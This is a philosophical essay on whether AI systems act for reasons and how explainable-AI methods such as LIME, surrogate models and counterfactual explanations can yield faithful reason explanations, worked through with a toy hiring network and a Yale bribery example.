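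The toy network alone doesn't determine whether something counts for or against April. She comes last only because the company sorts the scores from highest to lowest. If it sorted them from lowest to highest, she would come first, and her three employers would have helped her, even though the network would have the same weights and the same dispositions to produce numbers.

One could reply that the system includes the sorting step, or that training fixed the direction by rewarding high scores for people with good ratings. Both replies are reasonable, and they establish whether the employers counted for or against April in the company's ranking. But both get the direction from what the company wanted, so Graff could accept them and still deny that the system itself treats anything as counting against April.

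His point resembles the first part of Boghossian's Taking Condition, but it doesn't depend on the system being in control or open to blame, and it isn't an objection to the system's structure. In his dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff develops a formal model in which moral reasons have numerical weights and some reasons affect others. He also sketches how a procedure like the one that trains neural networks could set those weights. A system built this way could have explicit counterparts of most of what Herbert wants to know, but Graff still argues that AI systems do not have moral reasons.

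On the second family of views, which is interpretative, a reason explanation works by showing the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately, and that we must be able to assume the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. He argues that black-box models, and the methods designed to explain them, meet neither requirement.

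Suppose Herbert had rejected April himself because she changes jobs too often. If someone asked why that matters, he could say that new managers take a year to become useful. If they asked why that matters, he could talk about the cost to the company or the strain on its staff. We may disagree with him, but we can see what he cares about. With the toy network, we can't give further answers of this kind after "three employers in four years". We can add that past employees with similar records had low ratings, but this explains how the network came to work as it does, not what would make the decision look good from the network's point of view.

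Supporters of interpretation could say that we can attribute a concern to the system, such as finding people who will do well, as long as this makes sense of its behaviour. Whether that is legitimate depends on what interpretation in general is for. But the attributed concern must at least explain more than one output. If the system ranks people by how often they have moved, and does so despite clear evidence that a particular applicant will stay, then "wants to find people who will stay" describes it badly.

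Graff thinks causal explanations are a better model for what these methods provide, and he warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on systems too much. Suppose two of April's employers went bankrupt. Most people who count frequent moves against an applicant would ignore moves she couldn't avoid. So if Herbert reads that the system's reason was "three employers in only four years", he may assume it has allowed for the bankruptcies, but the toy network has no input for them. The statement "a third employer lowered the score by 7 points" is less likely to mislead him, but it is also less informative about which roles the facts played.

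This seems to be a good objection to careless reason explanations. It doesn't rule out careful ones, since one could tell Herbert that the system doesn't take into account why people changed jobs. Baum and colleagues already want the explanation to list disablers, and also noting which obvious disablers the system cannot detect would remove at least this false expectation. Herbert would then have the information he needs about the ranking, even if Graff is right that "reason" is the wrong word for it.

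### The argument from success

Baum and Schmidt have since defended the word in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, written with Maximilian Schlüter and Timo Speith. They argue that it can be fitting to explain AI outputs by the systems' own practical reasons and reasoning. Their premise is that we use AI systems because of how well they work for us. Schmidt presented a version of the paper in Utrecht in March 2026. According to the programme, Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), it concludes that such explanations can be faithful and are "not mere convenient fictions".

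The premise is plausible, but it needs further steps to reach this conclusion. The earlier paper by Baum and colleagues suggests some. There they describe a well-working system as one that responds to normative reasons across a broad range of situations, so that its good recommendations are no mere luck. One could then argue as follows:

1. We use a hiring system because it reliably recommends good candidates.
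2. It could hardly do this unless its outputs responded to facts that really favour those candidates.
3. Information that a system responds to in this way plays the role of a motivating reason.
4. So we can explain the system's outputs by its motivating reasons.

The second step is doubtful, because a system's success can show that it relies on something useful without showing what that is. The system might rely on something that merely correlates with the facts that matter. Suppose applicants from one postcode tend to have had excellent training, and the system favours the postcode without any information about the training. Its recommendations would be good, and the facts would support them, but its reason, in the functional sense, would be the postcode rather than the training.

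Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in the Quanta Magazine article that widens the gap. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structure of proteins, seems to work by very complex statistical associations, and we don't know what they are. Its great success alone doesn't give anyone a reason to cite for a particular prediction. If the associations have no equivalent in human concepts, the third obstacle remains however well the system works.

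The argument has a further weakness as a reply to Graff. The systems work well by the standard of what we want from them, which explains why we find it natural to sort their inputs into points for and against. But this doesn't obviously give the systems a perspective of their own, any more than keeping us comfortable gives a thermostat a concern for our comfort. Schmidt and Steffen show that Schmidt is willing to go some way towards granting systems such a perspective. She thinks an autonomous system is trustworthy for a user only if it shares the user's goal and pursues it competently. If "sharing a goal" means no more than tending to bring about what the user wants, many systems can do it, but Graff could reply that this is too little to count as a recognisable concern.

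The claim about faithfulness looks stronger on the functional account. April's three employers lowered her score, and they would have mattered less if the system had registered more experience, so an explanation that reports this isn't a fiction. It is uncertain whether a system has a reason whenever something plays the right role in producing its output, or whether the normative attitude Graff describes is also required.

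### Giving and asking for reasons

In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Leonardo Marchettoni (2025) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that any system able to play the game of giving and asking for reasons can have a place in the "space of reasons". This is Wilfrid Sellars's term for the practice of justifying what one says. Marchettoni argues that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks doesn't prevent systems that use them from qualifying as rational agents.

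For Brandom, to say something is to take on a commitment that others can ask you to defend. Muhammad describes the main rules of this practice in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. You can lose your entitlement to a claim if it is incompatible with something else you have said, and how you repair or withdraw it binds you afterwards. An agent's reasons come from its place in this practice, so nobody has to find them in its neurons or weights.

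If this is right, opacity is much less of a problem, since we can hold people to their commitments without knowing how their brains work. But this helps only with machines that can answer questions. A thermostat can't, and neither can a hiring system that only produces a ranked list. The company could attach a language model to the ranking system and have it answer Herbert's questions. The language model would then be the one playing the game, and its answers might have little to do with how the ranking system produced the list.

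For a language model that makes the recommendation itself, the question is whether it really takes on commitments. Suppose it counts April's moves against her, and Herbert tells it about the bankruptcies. It may politely withdraw the point and change its ranking. If it then counts another bankrupt employer against the next applicant, Herbert has some reason to doubt that the withdrawal committed it to anything. People also go back on what they have conceded, but others can hold it against them.

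Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, also starts from Brandom but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his view, current language models conform to regularities that look like rules without following rules, and sophisticated behaviour alone can't show that they take part in the practice. Taking part requires normative statuses, such as being committed or entitled, which he argues the models lack. Graff's wider view has a similar basis. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he thinks people make moral judgements as members of a community who learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and that AI systems are not fully part of that community.

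Sambrotta's argument needs a firm distinction between following a norm and behaving regularly. Marchettoni himself argued in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* (2014) that Brandom's account fails to separate norms from regularities of behaviour, and suggested that talk of normative attitudes can be translated into talk of dispositions. If that is correct, critics can't use Brandom's distinction to exclude language models from the space of reasons. But including them would then mean less than it seemed to, because having a place in that space would only require the right dispositions, as on the functional account. Graff's first objection was that dispositions are not enough.

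## How a false but simpler model can explain

Even if the hiring system has reasons in the functional sense, someone has to put them into a form Herbert can use. One way is to derive them from a simpler model of the system, much as scientists learn from models they know to be false. But Herbert wants to know what the system actually did, and a false model seems a poor way to find out.

### Idealisation, approximation and omission

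The standard example of a useful false model is the ideal gas. Physicists imagine a gas whose molecules take up almost no space and don't attract each other. Such a gas obeys the law

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. No real gas is like this. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, notes that real gases violate the law in various ways, sometimes significantly.

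The ideal gas law's error depends on the conditions. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it has terms for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24.6-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1 atmosphere and the van der Waals equation gives 0.996. For the same gas in a half-litre container, they give 49 and 39 atmospheres.

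Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the target, the thing one wants to know about. An idealisation is a separate system whose properties also describe the target inexactly. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is an approximation when applied to carbon dioxide, while the imaginary gas that obeys it perfectly is an idealisation. Only the idealisation introduces a new system to refer to, which Norton calls "novel reference". Other philosophers use "idealisation" for the deliberate falsehoods in such a model, for example that the molecules don't attract each other.

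Leaving something out is also different from idealising, because an incomplete description can be entirely true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which leaves out a lot of detail. The map is an idealisation because it also shows neat lines where the real tunnels are rarely straight.

All three are possible with the toy network, which gave April a score of −1 for four years of experience and three employers.

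- Omission: "Her three employers counted against her." This is true, but it leaves out her experience.
- Approximation: "Her third employer cost her about 5 points." The real figure is 7.
- Idealisation: imagine a simpler system that gives every applicant 5 points for each year of experience and takes away 7 for each employer. It has no hidden units. It gives April 20 − 21 = −1, which is correct, but it gives someone with nine years and three employers 24 instead of 15.

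### What a falsehood can contribute

Michael Strevens, Angela Potochnik and Catherine Elgin have each given an influential account of how falsehoods help people understand things. For Strevens, a falsehood can mark what makes no difference. Physicists know that molecules attract each other, so when they set the attraction to zero, they are indicating that it hardly affects the pressure of a dilute gas. They can check this with a more exact equation, which Sullivan describes as adding successive terms for the interactions, whose contributions become vanishingly small. Strevens still requires a model to be accurate about whatever does make a difference.

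Potochnik is more permissive. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses her example of vampire bats, which have to feed every night and give regurgitated blood to others that found no food. Biologists explain how this could have evolved by modelling it as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model has an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false, and they concern things that really do affect evolution. Biologists ignore them because chance and sexual reproduction would obscure the pattern they are interested in, which is the long-term benefit of returning favours. (Daniel Dennett also appeals to patterns when he defends treating things as rational agents.)

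Elgin calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks a model only has to be "true enough". Whether a model is true enough depends on what it is used for. The ideal gas law may be true enough to explain why a balloon expands as it rises, but not to design a high-pressure tank.

The three accounts can disagree about a particular explanation. Suppose April's foreign language added a little to her score, but Herbert's explanation treats it as having no effect. Strevens would allow this if she would have had the same rank without the language. Potochnik could allow it even if the language did affect her rank, as long as ignoring it made it easier to see how her job changes counted. Elgin's verdict would depend on what Herbert was trying to find out.

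All of this assumes that people can learn about one thing by reasoning about another. The philosopher Gabriele Contessa calls this surrogative reasoning, a term that goes back to Chris Swoyer. Contessa distinguishes between valid surrogative inferences, which follow from the model as its user interprets it, and sound ones, whose conclusions are also true of the target. For example, the simpler scoring system implies that a fourth employer would lower April's score by 7 points. That is true of the network, so the inference is sound. The system implies the same drop for someone with nine years of experience. That inference is also valid, but it isn't sound, because in the network the score would drop by only 1 point.

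### The rationalisation objection

Some critics, the best known of whom is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, think that any reasons read off a separate model are made up. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that "Explanations must be wrong". By an explanation she means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. If it matched the original perfectly, it would be equal to the original, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and its users can't tell when.

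Even the 90% may be too high, because agreement in outputs doesn't guarantee faithfulness, as Zerilli's example of predicting reoffending showed. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, and it may depend on race only through facts correlated with it.

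The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to models meant to replace the whole system. The statement "Her third employer cost April 7 points" is exactly right, but nobody could use it in place of the network. Rudin sees some value in this kind of information, but would call it a "trend" or a summary of predictions. In Norton's terms, a rough list of trends is an approximation, because it describes the system's outputs without introducing another system.

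Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using simple models from the start. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, agrees that people should use simple models when these perform equally well, and cites evidence that they often do on data in tables. A company that ranks applicants by a few boxes on a form might therefore not need an opaque system. It is less clear that simple rules could replace a system that reads whole CVs.

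Fleisher calls the critics' argument the rationalisation objection, and states what he considers its best version:

1. The explaining model computes a different function from the original system.
2. It also reproduces the original's outputs imperfectly.
3. If an explanation has both of these features, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, such explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

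Some critics have been less cautious. Fleisher quotes an earlier article in which Babic and colleagues call what people get from these explanations "ersatz understanding".

### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher accepts the first premise, since people use an explaining model because it works more simply than the original. He accepts the second for much the same reason as Rudin. He rejects the third, arguing that idealised scientific models have both features and still provide a lot of understanding. The ideal gas law misdescribes how molecules behave and makes inaccurate predictions at high pressure, but learning it still helps students understand gases better.

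This reply relies on Fleisher's account of understanding, in which people understand why something happened if they grasp an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regularities, possibly with exceptions, in how changing one thing changes another. To grasp the explanation, people have to accept it and be able to use the information. Fleisher offers this as one way to understand and leaves open whether there are others.

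The reply also depends on whether explanatory models resemble scientific ones in the right way. Fleisher argues that they do. His example is LIME, the linear method that Babic and colleagues call a rationalisation. He identifies three benefits of idealisation that LIME also has. The first is simplification, since a person could work out LIME's linear equation on paper. The second is flagging, Strevens's idea of marking what makes no difference, which LIME does by giving unimportant features no influence.

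The third benefit is that a simpler model can focus on one causal pattern by suppressing others, as the bat model does. LIME considers only small changes to the case, so a rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have helped, but not that a completely different borrowing history would also have helped. The borrowing history can affect the outcome, but the applicant can do much less about it.

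These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. Fleisher admits that a simple, obviously false model is trivial to build, so he counts the three features as signs of a good idealisation only when the model also succeeds in other ways, such as by making accurate predictions. LIME's models are simple and concentrate on small changes because of how the method builds them. A LIME model that picked out the wrong inputs could have all three features, so Herbert couldn't use them to tell a good explanation from a bad one. He would have to rely almost entirely on other evidence that the model is successful.

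Flagging also requires knowledge that Herbert doesn't have. A physicist who sees the attraction between molecules set to zero knows that the value is false and roughly when the attraction can be safely ignored. If April's foreign language is missing from an explanation, Herbert can't tell whether it made no difference or the method overlooked it.

Fleisher considers the worry that explaining models might be just-so stories, and replies that scientific models are in roughly the same position. We can understand the evolution of bats only through models, and we trust those models because they predict and explain well. He could have added that AI systems are in one respect easier to study than bats, since anyone with access to the hiring system can change a CV and run the system again, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of vampire bats with one thing changed.

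Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare at the moment. This supports the third premise more than it seems to, because that premise is qualified with "probably". If few current explanations succeed, the one Herbert receives probably won't give him much understanding. Fleisher can answer that this would be the fault of poor methods rather than of idealisation. That seems right, and it is enough to show that the general approach isn't hopeless, but Herbert would still need evidence about the particular explanation he has.

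### Whether an explanation has to be true

The philosopher Andrés Páez agrees that false models can help people understand AI systems, but he doesn't think they provide explanations in the traditional sense. Philosophers of science have usually held that an explanation has to be true. Otherwise, discarded theories, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, would count as explanations. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that explanations of opaque systems can't meet this requirement. He recommends aiming for understanding instead, because understanding can involve some falsehood.

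Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher have argued that one can explain a network's output by listing all its weights together with the input, which would seem to provide a true explanation. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that nobody can make sense of how the weights relate to the features of the input. He adds that nobody can verify the weights, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well.

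The point about verification seems mistaken if the company has the network. Many sets of weights might have predicted equally well, but the company's file contains only one, and anyone with the file can read it. The list of weights would therefore be true, but Herbert still couldn't use it. Räz describes a trade-off much like Søgaard's between faithfulness and simplicity, in which each idealisation that makes an explanation easier to grasp also makes it less factual.

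Two examples in Páez's article suggest where truth matters most. In one, from Duncan Pritchard, a man thinks vandals burned down his house, but the cause was faulty wiring. Pritchard concludes that the man doesn't understand why his house burned down. In the other, an engineer uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that this prevents the engineer from understanding the collapse.

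Páez uses the bridge example to question whether understanding why something happened requires truth. But the homeowner is wrong about the cause itself, while the engineer may use the false theory to reach a true conclusion about the cause, such as that one beam carried too much weight. The simpler scoring system could explain April's rank in the same way. It misdescribes how the network works, but it supports the true conclusion that her third employer lowered her score by 7 points.

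Fleisher seems to accept this limit. He says that if a bank tells applicants it rejected them because of low income, low income needs to be what drove the decision. Baum and colleagues set the same condition. So the model may contain falsehoods, but the reasons someone draws from it have to be true.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends a related standard called "bounded factivity", which means truth within openly acknowledged limits. The simpler scoring system can meet this standard. It gives exactly the right score to anyone, including April, whose number of employers is between half and twice their years of experience. If Herbert knows this, he can rely on the system for April but not for someone with nine years of experience and three employers.

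These limits would be much harder to find in a real system, and they might be too complicated to state. Räz points out that a simplified explanation can mislead people who don't know how it departs from the full story, but explaining the differences can overload them with the detail that the simplification was meant to spare them. An expert could guide each person through the differences that matter to them, but this is expensive.

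### A model of a model

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also finds something odd in the comparison with science, because a surrogate model represents another model, whereas simple and complicated models of a gas both represent gases. He focuses on "toy" surrogate models, which imitate an entire opaque system and are simple enough for people with no technical training to understand. For example, Bastani and colleagues extracted a small decision tree from a complex model that assessed patients' risk of type 2 diabetes.

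Páez argues that toy surrogates don't fit either of the main kinds of idealisation. A Galilean idealisation is a simplification that scientists hope to remove once they have better mathematics or faster computers. But removing every simplification from a surrogate would leave only the opaque system it was meant to explain. An Aristotelian idealisation keeps only the factors that made the difference, as Strevens requires. Páez thinks surrogates can't do this, because many of them may be equally accurate while using different features, and there is no known truth against which to judge them.

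The first argument is sound, but it is a weak objection because Strevens's idealisations aren't meant to be temporary either. The second is less convincing. Páez supports it with Letham and colleagues' remark that there may be many equally good interpretable models, but the latter trained their models on data to make predictions directly, so the models had no opaque system to represent.

Suppose two surrogate models match a hiring system equally well on past CVs, but one uses postcode and the other uses experience. Comparing outputs on those CVs can't show which surrogate is right. There is still a truth about which one is right, because changing only the postcode on some CVs would show whether the system responds to it.

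Páez values a surrogate for what it enables people to do, such as predict how the system would respond to a change or improve their chances next time. This is a sensible test of understanding, and researchers can run it with real users. But it may not be strict enough for someone who wants reasons, since a surrogate can predict well while using the wrong features.

When the target is itself a model, it is also easy to confuse how the explaining model represents the AI system with how the AI system represents the world. Sullivan separates these questions. A surrogate might correctly show that the system lowers people's scores for changing jobs often, but that wouldn't show that people who change jobs often do worse work.

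### Telling an idealisation from a deception

Sullivan gives an example of an idealisation that failed. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled how nitrogen pollution spreads. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms. The model failed because it distorted something people wanted to learn from it, which was how much of the pollution came from each source. Being false can't be enough to explain the failure, because the ideal gas law is also false.

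Her framework, SIDEs, is a four-step procedure for separating idealisations from deceptive explanations, and an explanation can fail at any step. She applies it to methods including counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change to the input that would have changed the result. Suppose the company interviews everyone who scores at least 4. A counterfactual explanation might be that April would have got an interview with one more year of experience, because her score would then have been 4.

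The procedure begins with the purpose of the explanation. April may want advice, while Herbert wants to know why the system ranked her so low. Sullivan warns that these purposes can conflict. If April's race had made the biggest difference to her score, a method that suggested only changes she could make would omit it, hiding the discrimination even if the advice was good.

The next step is to choose and justify a way of idealising that suits the purpose. Sullivan tries out Strevens's approach, which allows a model to distort only what makes no difference. She thinks Fleisher has shown that methods like LIME are meant to idealise in this way, but not that they succeed.

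To find out whether they do, one has to turn the approach into a test. Sullivan considers three:

- The *map* rule requires the explaining model to give the same output as the original for every input. She reports a study in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the two models used the same features.
- The *elimination* rule concerns the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any of them, alone or in combination, should leave the decision the same.
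- The *probability* rule relaxes either of the others, so that they only have to hold with a certain probability. This may be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but people who ask why they were rejected usually want the actual reason, not the most probable one.

If April's explanation implies that only her experience mattered, it fails the elimination rule. Her number of employers also mattered, since with two instead of three she would have scored 6 and got an interview. Read literally, however, the explanation is true but leaves out her employers. It becomes false only if April takes it to be complete.

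An explanation meant as advice needs a different test, because it matters what would happen if someone followed it. If April got her extra year of experience by taking a new job, she would have five years of experience and four employers, and her score would fall from −1 to −3. To avoid such mistakes, a method needs information about how one feature affects another. Sullivan notes that most work on this kind of advice doesn't try to include that information.

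Finally, researchers have to check how people interpret the explanations they receive. April should be able to tell whether she is getting advice or an account of why she was rejected. Researchers often skip this step. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included studies with users.

Sullivan concludes that counterfactual and feature-importance methods often fail as idealisations by Strevens's standard. One possible remedy is to use several methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of the same bond. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting results, and several explanations at once might confuse people like April. Another possible remedy is to adopt a looser standard, such as Potochnik's. Sullivan allows this only with an independent justification, since otherwise any failed explanation could count as a success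 of some other kind.

### A few considerations in place of thousands of influences

Herbert would probably like a short list of reasons, which might be that three employers in only four years counted strongly against April, that her grades counted in her favour, and that the first outweighed the second. In a large network, thousands of influences of different strengths may lie behind these few items. The effect of each can depend on many others, and some may involve patterns that have no name. The list treats a few considerations as separate, gives each a direction and a rough weight, and sets everything else to zero.

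Some of this is harmless. No single item in the toy network represents "three employers in only four years", but the phrase conveys that the number of employers counted for more because her experience was short. Herbert could use it to predict that the same number of employers would matter less for someone with a longer career.

Setting small influences to zero is more dangerous, because they can add up. Suppose a larger system simply adds effects together, and April misses its shortlist by 25 points. Her employers lower her score by 10 points, and 1,000 minor details of her CV, such as its length and choice of verbs, lower it by 0.03 points each. Her employers would top any list of the biggest influences, but she would still have missed the shortlist by 15 points without that penalty. The minor details lower her score by 30 points in total, so without them she would have made the shortlist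 by 5 points.

This doesn't happen in a dilute gas, where the interactions physicists ignore have little effect even when added together. Applying Sullivan's elimination rule would reveal the problem, because it requires removing the supposedly irrelevant features in combination as well as one at a time. Nobody could test every combination of 1,000 details, but replacing them all at once with typical values would be enough here.

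In this case, no small set of those details would explain why April missed the shortlist, but a method designed to report the three biggest influences would still report three.

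## Deriving reasons from a simpler stand-in model

Philosophers who discuss simplified models of AI systems usually take LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as their example, whether they defend such models or reject them as rationalisations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain single predictions. It is "local" because its simple model only has to imitate the system for cases similar to the one being explained. It is "model-agnostic" because it uses only the system's outputs, so it works with any kind of system.

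Baum and colleagues think one could use such models to find reasons. One would build a simpler system that makes roughly the same recommendations as the original for applicants similar to April, and design it so that people can properly attribute reasons to it. They don't count LIME's explanations as reason explanations, but they think one can extract reasons from them.

### How LIME builds its model

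Suppose a system has labelled a photo "wolf". LIME explains this in five steps:

1. It divides the photo into patches of similar pixels. (In a text, the parts would be words.) People can understand these parts, even if the system represents the photo in some other way.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the system on every copy and records the output, such as the probability of "wolf".
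4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, matching the copies with high weights most closely.

The simple model is usually linear, with one coefficient for each patch it uses. Those patches and their coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the task as finding the simple model g that minimises

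L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

- x is the case to explain, and f is the opaque system.
- g is a candidate from some chosen family of simple models, such as linear ones.
- πₓ gives each altered copy z its weight. The usual formula is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
- L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For each copy, one squares the difference between the two outputs and multiplies it by the copy's weight. L is the total.
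- Ω measures the complexity of g. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for models with up to K coefficients and to infinity for longer ones, so K is a strict limit on length.

This is much like Søgaard's trade-off between disagreement and length, except that disagreements near x count for more.

Someone still has to choose the parts, the distance measure, σ and K. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some choices rule out a good explanation. For example, if the parts are image patches, their presence or absence can't explain why a system labels sepia-toned photos "retro". If the system is highly non-linear even near x, there may be no faithful linear model of it.

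To test faithfulness, they applied LIME to simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features LIME should find. On average it found more than 90% of them, which is good evidence that LIME can identify which inputs a simple system uses. The test didn't check whether LIME correctly described what each input did, which is what Herbert needs to settle a disagreement of relation.

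### Huskies and wolves

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to label a photo "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the other two labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again.

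| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This was early evidence that explanations can help people catch a system that gets the right answers for bad reasons. The study was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues say, and it had no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a few students might have noticed the snow anyway. It was also a favourable case for LIME, because the classifier depended on one visible feature, the snow, and the students only had to recognise that this was the wrong feature to use. They didn't have to work out whether the snow changed the significance of something else in the photo.

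### A place at Yale won by bribery

Baum and colleagues describe a version of April's case in which that sort of question matters. Yale accepted April after her mother bribed the school, and both Herbert and the system have this information. The system treats the bribe as a disabler, so her degree no longer counts in her favour, and also as a reason against her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who in this version has few scruples, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he sees the bribe as a reason to hire April, since it shows that she comes from a rich, well-connected family.

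The following scores, which are invented, fit this description of the system. April is in the top right cell.

| | No bribe | Bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| No Yale | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A Yale degree adds 0.3 to an applicant's score, but it adds nothing if there is a bribe. A bribe also lowers the score of applicants who didn't go to Yale by 0.2, so it counts against them even though they have no Yale degree for it to disable.

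With only two features, there are just four possible applications, so LIME doesn't need a random sample. If all four have equal weight, the best linear model is

score = 0.575 + 0.15 × Yale − 0.35 × bribe,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The Yale coefficient is the average of 0.3 and 0, which are the effects of Yale without and with a bribe. The bribe coefficient is the average of −0.2 and −0.5, the effects of the bribe without and with Yale.

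Going to Yale didn't raise April's score, although it adds 0.15 in this model. If Herbert deleted Yale from her application and ran the system again, her score would still be 0.3. The figure of 0.15 is also wrong for applicants without a bribe, because Yale raises their scores by twice that amount.

Different coefficients wouldn't solve the problem, because any linear model gives Yale the same effect with a bribe as without one and so can't represent the disabler.

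Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how faithful the simple model is. Here that estimate would give little warning, because the model is wrong by only 0.075 for each application and accounts for about 87% of the variation in the scores.

### How the neighbourhood changes the reason

Equal weights are not in the spirit of LIME, which is supposed to concentrate on cases like April's. Suppose we halve an application's weight for each feature that differs from hers. (LIME's formula does exactly this if D² is the number of features that differ and σ² is about 1.44.) April's own application then has a weight of 1, the two that differ in one feature have ½, and the one that differs in both has ¼. The best linear model becomes

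score = 0.633 + 0.10 × Yale − 0.40 × bribe.

The system hasn't changed, and neither has April, but Yale now helps her by a third less and the bribe hurts her more. The coefficients continue to move as the neighbourhood shrinks:

| Weight multiplied by this for each difference | Yale | Bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 1/2 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 1/10 | 0.03 | −0.47 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the Yale coefficient approaches 0 and the bribe coefficient approaches −0.5. These figures are correct in one sense, since they show how April's score would change if one of the two facts were different. A supporter of LIME could therefore say that the mistake was using too wide a neighbourhood.

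A narrow neighbourhood removes the false claim that Yale helped April, but it doesn't restore the disabler. Herbert would learn that the bribe lowered April's score by 0.5 and that Yale made no difference. He would get the same explanation from a system that never gives anyone credit for Yale and takes off 0.5 for a bribe. Yet he might reasonably think that only one of the two systems understands the value of a Yale degree.

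How to choose the neighbourhood is also unclear. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type depends on such a choice, and that the results mean little unless researchers report it. For LIME, the choice is which altered cases count as local. Reporting it would help an expert, but Herbert wouldn't know how to interpret a value of σ.

### What turns a weight into a reason

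Baum and colleagues want a reason explanation to identify disablers as well as reasons. In the bribery example, one more term is enough for this:

score = 0.5 + 0.3 × Yale − 0.2 × bribe − 0.3 × (Yale × bribe).

The last term applies only to applicants with both features and exactly cancels the benefit of Yale. If it were −0.1, the bribe would be an attenuator rather than a disabler. The model with the cancelling term gives all four scores correctly and separates the two roles of the bribe. Herbert can now see that he agrees with the system about the 0.3 and disagrees about the 0.2, two judgements that the single figure of −0.40 had combined.

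Extra terms make explanations longer, however. A system with 20 features has 190 pairs, and a disabler might itself depend on a third fact. Someone has to decide which combinations to test, probably by thinking about what usually disables what, and could miss the one that mattered.

Even the correct equation doesn't fully determine the bribe's role. A rule that gives 0.3 to everyone involved in bribery, whatever their other qualities, would produce the same four scores. Under that rule, the bribe overrides everything rather than just cancelling the effect of Yale. One could test this by improving the grades on an application that mentions a bribe. If the score rises, there is no such rule.

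The figure of −0.2 is also problematic because it comes from applicants whose parents bribed Yale but who didn't go there. Such people may exist, since bribes can fail, but the training data would contain very few of them, so the system's score for them might be little more than an accident of training. Sarpong and Commey list unrealistic altered inputs among the common causes of failure in these methods. Here the unrealistic input is the only way to tell whether the bribe itself counts against an applicant.

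Someone also has to put the feature into words. Baum and colleagues suggest that if LIME highlights snow in a photo labelled "wolf", we can infer that the system's reason was that the photo shows snow. But Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier responded to snow or a light background, so "the bottom of the photo is pale" might be a better description. Testing the classifier on a photo of a husky on white sand would help to decide between them. Either description will do for a developer who just wants to know that the classifier is broken, but the choice matters more in hiring. If "Yale" has a large coefficient, the system might be responding to the university's reputation or to its location, and only reputation is a plausible reason to hire someone. Replacing Yale with Harvard, and then with a little-known college in New Haven, would give some evidence of which it is.

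These additions supply what the functional account of reasons requires. They wouldn't satisfy Graff, who also requires a normative attitude.

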